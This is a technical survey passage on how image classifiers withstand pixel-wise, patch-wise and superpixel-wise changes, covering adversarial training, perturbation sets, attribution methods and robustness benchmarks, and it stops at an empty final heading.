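# Robustness of image classifiers to pixel-wise, patch-wise and superpixel-wise changes

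## Images, classifiers, perturbations and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a digital picture and returns a label for what the picture shows. It is robust to a kind of change if changes of that kind do not alter the label. A network can be robust to faint noise spread over the whole picture and still return a different label when somebody puts a small sticker on the table in the photograph, or when one region of the scene turns grey.

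Robustness to image changes matters for security because an attacker may alter what a camera records. It also matters for explanation, because several popular methods for explaining a classifier's answer alter the image and record how the output changes. The explanation therefore depends on how the classifier reacts to altered images.

### Pictures as arrays, classifiers as functions

An image classifier takes a picture as an array of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files store each value in 8 bits, so values change in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used a typical network of its time, which passes an array of this size through eight layers and returns a probability for each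 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

The function's behaviour depends on its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where x is the image and y is the correct label. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

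### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the shortest vector r that, when added to an image x, makes a network give it a chosen wrong label, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. Their approximate optimiser found a change that worked for every image they tried. One network labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two 8-bit steps. They named such images adversarial examples.

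Random noise does far less harm than optimised changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The noise made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain how tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight raises the score by εmn. With 150,528 inputs, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the score rises by about 5.9, though no input changes by more than one 8-bit step. If every weight has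 magnitude 0.01, changes of the same size with random signs typically shift the score by about 0.015. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are designed to behave nearly linearly so that they train easily. Their corresponding method, which takes one step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient, changed the label that the ImageNet network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph at ε = 0.007. Theorists have continued to study the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from two pictures that look identical to the eye but receive different labels.

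### Three ways to measure a change

Norms are the usual way to measure the size of a change to an image, where the change is a list of the amounts added to the pixel values. The L0 norm counts the nonzero amounts. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared amounts, which is the ordinary distance between the original and changed images. The L∞ norm is the largest single amount, ignoring its sign.

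| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0, 0, 0.9) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first change is faint noise. The second turns one dark pixel white, like a tiny sticker. The second change is smaller than the first in L0 but eighteen times larger in L2.

A perturbation set is the collection of altered images that a classifier must label the same as the original image x. For pixel-wise perturbations, the set contains every image x + δ where a chosen norm of δ is at most a small radius ε. All pixels may change within that limit.

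### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of robust training as one expression. For N training images it amounts to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner part is the attack. For each image $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, it searches the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$ for the change $\delta_i$ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, which searches for weights that keep this worst loss low on average over all N images. Training against such worst cases is called adversarial training.

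No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite the name, climbs the loss here:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point inside the perturbation set.
2. With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
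3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the image has left the perturbation set, move it back to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

On the three-pixel image, let the set be an L∞ ball with ε = 0.04, let α be 0.03, and suppose the gradient has signs (+, −, +) throughout. Starting from the original, the first step gives (0.23, 0.47, 0.13). The second gives (0.26, 0.44, 0.16). Every value is now 0.06 from its original, which is more than ε, so the projection clips the result to (0.24, 0.46, 0.14).

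For an L2 set, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens any change longer than ε. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, trained a robust GoogLeNet this way, with ε = 3 and seven steps of 0.5. A change of length 3, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, alters each value by about two 8-bit levels. After each attack, training updates the network's weights as usual on the altered images, so the next attack is computed on the updated network.

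Training on random noise of the same size would take less computation, but it barely improves robustness to adversarial examples. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise of ±ε only reduced the error to 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case that gradients can reach. They acknowledged that an isolated worse point could still exist, so a failed PGD attack doesn't prove robustness. Another limitation is that the objective constrains the network only inside $\mathcal{S}$. They chose an L∞ ball for $\mathcal{S}$ and left richer notions of similarity to future research.

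### One photograph, altered three ways

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. A pixel-wise perturbation of this photograph would shift each pixel value by a step or two, and the result would look the same to a person.

Brown and colleagues instead laid a printed sticker on the table and took the picture again. VGG16 classified the new photo as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view. This is a patch-wise perturbation, a change confined to one small contiguous area where pixels may take any value. To make the sticker, they pasted a digital patch into many images at random positions, sizes and angles, and used gradients to adjust it so that the average log-probability of "toaster" rose. The result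 therefore did not depend on this particular scene. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) simplified the attack to a rectangle of fixed size whose position and content the attacker chooses, and compared it to an L0 attack whose changed pixels must be adjacent.

The third kind of change alters a superpixel, a connected group of pixels of similar colour. For example, half of the banana might turn flat grey, along its own outline. *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011) describes SLIC, a segmentation algorithm that produces such regions. SLIC spreads a chosen number of centres over the image on a regular grid and assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, measured by a combination of colour and position, searching only a small window around each centre. It then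 moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, repeats both steps about ten times, and assigns any disconnected pixels to a neighbouring superpixel. The user sets the number of superpixels and can also set the weight of position relative to colour, so the regions depend on these choices as well as on the image.

One formula covers both the sticker and the grey region. Let m be a mask with 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, let z be a filler image, and let ⊙ mean multiplication pixel by pixel:

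$$\bar{x} = x\odot(1-m) + z\odot m$$

An attacker optimises z against the network, whereas region removal uses a fixed filler such as grey, black or blur. The difference is large in practice. Brown and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control, and it worked much less well than their optimised patch. A classifier that withstands every filling of a region also withstands grey there, but the reverse doesn't follow. Superpixel-wise perturbations also include a milder change that adds the same noise to every pixel in a superpixel, which preserves the texture.

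### Four ways to make an attribution map

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores how much each pixel or region contributed to a prediction. The oldest of the four methods here uses the input gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated a class's score, for images close to the given one, by a weighted sum of the pixel values. The weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, all computed in one backward pass through the network. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels.

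If the score is the probability p of the correct label, this gradient differs from the one PGD uses only by a scalar factor. The loss is then −log p, and its gradient is −1/p times the gradient of p. Adversarial training against pixel noise therefore acts on the quantity that a gradient map shows.

For a standard model, one trained on unaltered images, gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an amount too small to notice, with the label correct all the way, and found that the derivatives at a single pixel swung sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map $M$, and averages over n such copies:

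$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

In the SmoothGrad experiments, which were judged by eye, adding noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and averaging more than about 50 copies changed little. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the average is slightly less local than the plain gradient, but much of the noise in the map cancels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad on its own maps, leaves open whether this noise reflects real features of the model or a weakness of the method.

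Occlusion with a sliding grey patch needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". The score at each position is the original probability minus the probability with the square in place. Bansal and colleagues moved the square three pixels at a time, which requires 66 × 66 = 4,356 altered images per map if the square is 29 pixels wide.

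LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into superpixels, greyed out a random selection, recorded the classifier's score, and repeated this many times. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to altered images that stay closer to the original:

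$$\min_{w}\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

Here z′ is a list with a one for each visible superpixel and a zero for each hidden one, z is the image it produces, f(z) is the classifier's score and $\pi_x$ is the closeness weight. To keep the explanation readable, only a limited number of superpixels can have a non-zero weight.

Suppose an image has two superpixels, a dog's face and a ball, and the score for "dog" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.2 without the face, 0.8 without the ball and 0.1 with neither. A constant of 0.1 plus 0.7 for the face and 0.1 for the ball fits all four scores, so the map gives the face 0.7 and the ball 0.1. With 50 superpixels there are about 10¹⁵ possible selections, so LIME can only sample them, and a different random seed gives a different sample. The choice of segmentation also matters. LIME uses Quick-Shift by default, according to *Effect of Superpixel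 Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), whereas Bansal and colleagues used SLIC. Some behaviour cannot be explained by which regions are visible or hidden. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

The gradient and SmoothGrad probe a classifier with tiny or noisy changes to all pixels, while occlusion and LIME remove whole regions. Bansal and colleagues compared standard models with pixel-robust models, which are adversarially trained against pixel-wise perturbations. The pixel-robust models gave steadier gradient-based maps but not consistently steadier maps from occlusion or LIME. This raises the question of how robustness to pixel noise affects robustness to patch and superpixel changes, and the explanations that depend on those changes.

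## Stating the perturbation set and comparing its size with others

Whether robustness to pixel noise extends to patches and superpixels depends on which altered images each kind of change includes. If we write the three perturbation sets as formulas, we can check whether one contains another and how far the images in each set are from the original.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured failure in the same way for every perturbation set. If $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the set of altered versions of an image x, and y is the correct label, a classifier f has the adversarial error rate

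$$R(f;\mathcal{S})=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x')\neq y \text{ for at least one } x'\in\mathcal{S}(x)\,\big]$$

An image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels even one member of its perturbation set. Work on patches often uses a slightly different condition, that f(x′) equals f(x) for every member x′. A classifier that gives every image the same label meets this condition, so *MRCert* (2026), a method for proving robustness to patches, also assumes that the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly.

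### The norm ball

For pixel-wise perturbations, the set is a ball around the original image:

$$\mathcal{B}_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x'\in[0,1]^n : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here n is the number of values in the image and p determines the norm. The ball is convex, meaning the average of any two allowed images is also allowed, so PGD can move through it in any direction.

A radius is hard to interpret unless the norm is also stated. Adding ε to each of n values gives a change with an L2 norm of ε√n. For a 224-by-224 colour image, √n is about 388, so the L2 ball with radius 3 contains the whole L∞ ball with radius 3/388 ≈ 0.0077. The same L2 ball also contains the image in which one black pixel has turned white. That change has an L2 norm of √3 ≈ 1.7, but it is outside any small L∞ ball.

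### Patches with free content and free location

The patch set uses the mask formula, with both the mask and the filler left to the attacker:

$$\mathcal{P}_s(x)=\{(1-m)\odot x+m\odot z \;:\; m\in M_s,\; z\in[0,1]^n\}$$

$M_s$ contains one mask for every position of an s × s square. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the set this way for rectangles, and assumes that the defender knows the size of the patch but not its location or content. Its ImageNet tests use squares that cover 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels, which have sides of about 22, 32 and 39 pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

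A 32-pixel square has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions, and an attacker can change 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values at each. The patch set is the union of 37,249 boxes, one for each position, and it isn't convex. Averaging an image that has a patch in the top left corner with one that has a patch in the bottom right corner gives an image with two half-transparent patches, which no single patch can produce. An attacker can use PGD to optimise the content at one position, but has to search over positions separately.

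Papers differ in how much freedom they give the attacker. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) starts with a weak attacker who can only use the corners of the image, then allows any location. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) treats the patch size as unknown and requires only that it be much smaller than the image. An unknown size is realistic, but a proof must cover a specified set of masks, so certification methods usually fix the size.

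Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) relaxed the limit further in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They attacked CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions, using both L∞ noise and patches. For patches, they optimised the mask as well as the content, and penalised large masks instead of fixing the patch size. The penalty tends to keep the patch small, but the attack's success rate doesn't give a robust accuracy for any particular patch size.

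### Fixed fillers

Region removal uses the same formula with a fixed filler $z_0$ in place of the free $z$. Bansal and colleagues used a black or grey image as $z_0$ for their sliding patch. In an 8-bit image, a 29 × 29 square has 256²⁵²³ possible fillers at each position, roughly 10⁶⁰⁷⁶. If grey is the only filler, there are 196 × 196 = 38,416 altered images in total.

A computer can run the classifier on all 38,416. If the label never changes, the classifier is certainly robust to a grey square of that size on that photograph, and no attack or further proof is needed. If the patch can have any content, a tester can't check every case this way and must either run an attack, which may miss the worst filling, or prove a bound. The result for grey is therefore easier to establish, but it covers a very small part of the patch set.

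### Superpixels

Suppose a segmentation algorithm has cut the image into K superpixels, with masks $m_1,\dots,m_K$ that cover the image without overlapping. A list b of K zeros and ones selects the superpixels to hide:

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\{(1-m_b)\odot x+m_b\odot z_0 \;:\; b\in\{0,1\}^K\},\qquad m_b=\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k m_k$$

LIME draws its sample from these images. If b may have only one entry equal to 1, there are only K altered images, and checking them all is quick.

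The full set is too large to use as a robustness requirement. It includes the list of all ones, which turns every photograph into the same grey image, and no classifier can give that image the right label for both a dog and a banana. A sensible requirement caps the number of hidden superpixels. The cap matters even more if the attacker can choose the filler, because an attacker who fills every superpixel can then produce any image.

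The masks also vary with the photograph and the segmentation settings, unlike the squares in $M_s$. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2023) tried several position weights in SLIC. At the usual weight of 10, the regions followed the colours in the image. At 1,000, SLIC cut the image into equal squares, so hiding one superpixel would be the same as placing a filler square on a fixed grid.

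### Two terms with two meanings each

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, used "patch-wise" for clustered noise that covers the whole image, not for replacing a patch. Ordinary iterative attacks cut off any change beyond ε. Gao and colleagues spread this excess equally over the surrounding pixels, added a fixed step in the direction of the result, and clipped everything to ε again, which makes the noise form blotches. They wanted the noise to fool networks that the attacker cannot inspect. They reasoned that different networks rely on different parts of a picture, but that these parts usually consist of clustered pixels.

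Their limit was an L∞ norm of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, so all their altered images lie in a norm ball. A classifier with a guarantee for that ball would withstand them all, but the guarantee would not cover a sticker, which can change a value by up to 255.

"Superpixel-wise" is ambiguous in a similar way. For Bansal and colleagues, a superpixel-wise change was the removal of superpixels, as in LIME. Dong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, instead added noise that is the same throughout each superpixel, partly because ordinary pixel noise disturbs the smooth areas of a photograph and is easier to detect. In symbols, the altered image is

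$$x'=x+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k\,m_k$$

where $\delta_k$ holds one shift for each colour channel. Oe and colleagues also shifted whole superpixels, one colour channel at a time, and kept every value within 4/255 of the original.

The two meanings imply very different sizes. Ho, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *SPARC*, give the L2 norm of uniform noise as

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{k} n_k\,\|\delta_k\|_2^2}$$

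where $n_k$ is the number of pixels in superpixel k. One of 50 equal superpixels has about 1,004 pixels. Shifting all its values by 4/255 gives a norm of about 0.86. If grey differs from the image by 0.25 on average, turning the same superpixel grey gives about 13.7, sixteen times as much. Both meanings occur in the work of Ho and colleagues, who rank superpixels by how far the classifier's score falls when each is hidden, and then attack the important ones by shifting their colours.

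*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also combines superpixels with patches, using SLIC to shape the pattern inside a printed patch. The perturbation is still patch-wise, because the superpixels only restrict what the patch may contain.

### How large the changes are

The L2 norm gives a common scale for comparing the sets. Suppose the root-mean-square difference between the image and a grey filler is 0.25, or about 64 steps on an 8-bit scale. Hiding N pixels then changes 3N values, and the L2 norm of the change is 0.25 × √(3N). For a square of side s, this is about 0.433s. The table uses the five patch sizes and the 50 superpixels from the tests by Bansal and colleagues, and compares each change to ε = 3, the radius at which they trained their robust GoogLeNet.

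| Change to a 224 × 224 image | Pixels changed | L2 norm | Multiple of ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square, side 5 | 25 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Grey square, side 17 | 289 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Grey square, side 29 | 841 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Grey square, side 41 | 1,681 | 17.8 | 5.9 |
| Grey square, side 53 | 2,809 | 23 | 7.7 |
| One of 50 superpixels turned grey | about 1,004 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| 25 of 50 superpixels turned grey | about 25,088 | 69 | 23 |
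| Noise of 4/255 on every value | 50,176 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

Only the smallest square lies inside the training ball. The limit is between side lengths of 6 pixels (norm 2.6) and 7 pixels (norm 3.03). If LIME hides each superpixel with probability one half, a typical altered image has about 25 hidden superpixels and is 23 times as far from the original as the farthest image used in training against pixel noise.

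These norms scale with the assumed difference between the filler and the pixels it replaces, and the actual difference varies between regions of the same photograph. A black filler over a bright sky might differ from it by 0.75, which would triple the norms. A grey filler over a grey wall changes almost nothing, so even a large square there may stay inside the ball.

A patch with free content can change an image more than a grey patch can. Any value between 0 and 1 can be moved by at least 0.5, so the largest perturbation within a 5 × 5 patch always has a norm of at least 0.5 × √75 ≈ 4.3. The set of all 5 × 5 patches therefore always extends beyond the ball of radius 3, whereas a grey 5 × 5 square would usually be inside it.

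The last row of the table shows that one kind of change can have a smaller norm than another without being a special case of it. Noise of 4/255 on every value has a smaller L2 norm than a grey square of side 17, but it changes every pixel, so no set of small patches contains it. The grey square changes its values by about 0.25, sixteen times the limit of the L∞ ball with radius 4/255. Neither the ball nor the set of small patches contains the other, and they share only patches in which no value changes by more than 4/255.

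A change with a smaller norm can still mislead a classifier. The untargeted attack by Ho and colleagues, which counts any wrong label as a success, misled a standard network on almost every image. Its changes had an average L2 norm of about 2.6, the same as that of a grey square with a side of 6 pixels. The direction of a change matters as well as its length, and in a linear classifier the effect of direction can be calculated exactly.

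### Two linear classifiers that swap places

Consider a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, and a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the 10,000 pixel values plus a constant. The classifier labels an image "dog" if the score is positive and "not a dog" if it is negative. The score for this image is 2, so a change has to lower it by more than 2 to alter the label.

The spread classifier has a weight of 0.01 on each of the 10,000 pixels. The block classifier has a weight of 0.1 on each pixel of one 10 × 10 block and 0 elsewhere. Both weight vectors have an L2 norm of 1, since 10,000 × 0.01² = 100 × 0.1² = 1.

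The largest possible shift in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights for L∞ noise of size ε, and ε times the L2 norm of the weights for an L2 ball of radius ε. For a free patch in which each pixel can change by up to 1, it is the largest sum of absolute weights that the patch can cover.

| Allowed change | Spread classifier | Block classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise of 0.03 on every pixel | 3 | 0.3 |
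| Any change with L2 norm 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free 10 × 10 patch | up to 1 | up to 10 |

The spread classifier withstands the patch but fails against the noise, while the block classifier does the opposite. This reversal in ranking can't be predicted from their robustness in the L2 norm, which is the same for both. The patch figures assume white pixels, whose values can fall by 1. With mid-grey pixels, the figures halve to 0.5 and 5, and the ranking is unchanged.

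The block classifier also shows why the attacker should be free to choose the patch's location. A 10 × 10 patch has 91 × 91 = 8,281 possible positions. To lower the score by more than 2, it must cover more than 20 pixels of the block, even if those pixels are white and the patch is black. If the block is not near the border, only 185 positions cover that many. A tester who placed one patch at random would miss the weakness about 98% of the time.

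The content that covers the block also affects whether the label changes. Suppose the pixels in the block have an average brightness of 0.6. Covering the block with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is too little to change the label, but covering it with black lowers the score by 6, which is enough.

The spread classifier withstands any 10 × 10 patch but not the removal of 25 of the 50 superpixels, which turns half the image grey. If every hidden pixel was 0.25 brighter than the filler, the classifier's score falls by 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 12.5. The same removal lowers the block classifier's score by at most 2.5.

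Tramèr and Boneh constructed a task in which better training could not fix the problem these two classifiers have, because no choice of weights does. Each example has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and d weak features, which are mostly noise but lean very slightly towards the label. If d = 10,000 and each weak feature has a mean of +0.02 or −0.02, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

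L∞ noise of 0.04 can shift the sum of the weak features by 400 and reverse most of the answers, but it barely moves the strong feature. A change with an L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, much like a tiny patch, but it shifts the sum of the weak features by at most 2. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier for this task, linear or not, has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over these two perturbation sets, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

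The result concerns an artificial distribution, and the two researchers say that such simple distributions may not show that adversarial examples are inevitable on real data. The result still rules out a general theorem that robustness to small changes everywhere implies robustness to large changes in a few places.

### When a guarantee carries over

There is one situation in which a guarantee does extend to another kind of change. If every member of $\mathcal{S}_1(x)$ is also a member of $\mathcal{S}_2(x)$, then

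$$R(f;\mathcal{S}_1)\le R(f;\mathcal{S}_2)$$

The proof is that any altered image in the smaller set that the classifier mislabels is also in the larger set, so it counts as a failure there too.

A guarantee for the L∞ ball with radius 4/255 therefore covers all the superpixel noise that Oe and colleagues allow, and a guarantee for free patches covers grey, black and blurred patches of the same size. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), which certifies classifiers that give several labels per image, states that its bounds hold whether a patch contains an optimised attack or random noise. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* points out that a certificate for square patches also covers any other shape that fits inside the square, because the attacker may leave some of the square's pixels unchanged.

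However, a changed region has to fit entirely inside the patch, so equal area isn't enough. One of 50 superpixels covers 2% of the image on average, the same as a 32 × 32 patch. But a superpixel of 1,004 pixels fits inside a square of 1,024 pixels only if it is almost exactly that square, so one that follows the outline of a banana doesn't fit. A certificate for 2% patches therefore covers very few average-sized superpixels. Adversarial eyeglass frames, one of the attacks that Wu and colleagues simulated, cover 6.5% of the pixels. A square of that area would be about a quarter as wide as the picture, but the frames stretch across the face, so only a larger square could contain them.

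One perturbation set can also contain another without this being of much practical use. Jacob and colleagues describe patches as a special case of changes with a limited L0 norm. A guarantee against changes to any 841 pixels would cover every 29 × 29 patch. But there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ ways to choose 841 pixels from 50,176, and only 38,416 of them form such a square, so the L0 guarantee is much harder to obtain than the one needed.

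The inequality holds for true error rates and certificates, but measured error rates can violate it if the attack on the larger set is weak. Suppose that the true error rate on the larger set is 60%, but PGD finds errors on only 50% of the images. A better attack on the smaller set might then find errors on 55%, and the classifier would wrongly appear less robust on the smaller set.

When neither set contains the other, robustness to one may still transfer to the other, but only an experiment can show this. Both linear classifiers would withstand both the noise and the patch if their initial scores were above 10 instead of 2. Wu and colleagues found that adversarially training networks against L∞ noise gave only limited protection against eyeglass frames and stickers.

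## Testing pixel-wise robustness, and what training for it changes in the network

Testing whether robustness to pixel noise carries over to patches or superpixels requires a network that is robust to pixel noise. This is hard to establish, because many defences seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack.

### The test procedure

The tester first chooses a norm and a radius. The norm is usually L∞, with a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to show how accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes.

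The tester then measures clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly, and attacks each of those images. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that keep the correct label under every attack tried. The measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it.

Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a suite that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It leaves the tester no settings to tune, and combines four attacks:

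- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent on the usual loss, with a step size that shrinks when progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss, which helps when the usual one gives no usable gradient.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change is within the radius.
- Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The squares stay within the radius, so the perturbation is still pixel-wise.

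*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), gives an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network labelled 46 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. A simple PGD attack left 29 correct, or 58%. APGD-CE left 27, and APGD-DLR then caused one more error, reducing robust accuracy to 52%. With only 50 images, the standard error is about 7 points, so the example shows how robust accuracy is calculated rather than how good the network is. On the leaderboard, the same network has a robust accuracy of 59.53%.

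The gap between attacks can be much larger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a fast training method whose CIFAR-10 network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. At the same radius of 8/255, a network adversarially trained with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 84.89% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

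AutoAttack is less useful for comparing standard models, because it defeats nearly all of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, therefore uses milder attacks. It also repeats earlier criticisms that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

### Masked gradients

A network has masked gradients if its gradients give an attacker no useful direction, although harmful changes exist nearby. Simply multiplying the network's raw scores by a large constant can cause this. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is 5 higher than for "cat", its only other class. The probability of "dog" is then 0.993, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is about 0.007, which is enough for PGD to follow. If we multiply every score by 100, the network gives every image the same label as before, but the gradient shrinks to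 about 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so PGD never moves and the network looks robust.

The loss in APGD-DLR removes this particular trick. With $z_i$ for the raw score of class i, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the largest and third-largest scores, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and leaves the loss unchanged. (The formula needs at least three classes.)

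If Square Attack fools the network on many images where the gradient attacks failed, the gradients are misleading. If extra steps and random restarts keep lowering the accuracy, the attack has not yet converged. Another check is to attack at a very large radius. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same flat grey, so a network can keep at most 0.1% accuracy on a test with 1,000 equally common classes. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has failed.

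Croce and colleagues also restrict which networks they accept. A network must have gradients that are generally non-zero, involve no randomness, and run no optimisation loop while it classifies. They argue that defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness. For accepted networks, they still invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, and they want the leaderboard to show the lowest accuracy that any known attack achieves.

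### What the best ImageNet classifiers achieve

A Swin-L, a transformer with about 197 million weights, leads RobustBench's ImageNet table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports considerably better results with its largest network, a ViT-g/14 transformer trained on web-scale data.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
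| Best pixel-robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| Leading Swin-L on RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the highest recent figure, 71.54% under AutoAttack, in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They used a large number of artificial training images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether such images resemble the benchmark's test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

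Small differences between the top ImageNet networks on RobustBench mean little. RobustBench evaluates them on 5,000 images, and the leading Swin-L beats the runner-up by 0.12 percentage points, or six images. The runner-up, also a Swin-L, scores 59.56% on RobustBench but 62.3% in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different sample of 1,000 images, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

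Pixel-robust networks are still generally less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 pixel-robust ImageNet networks with standard models of the same architecture. The robust networks were on average 8.52 points less accurate, ranging from 20.51 points below their standard counterparts to 0.39 points above.

### A certificate from Gaussian noise

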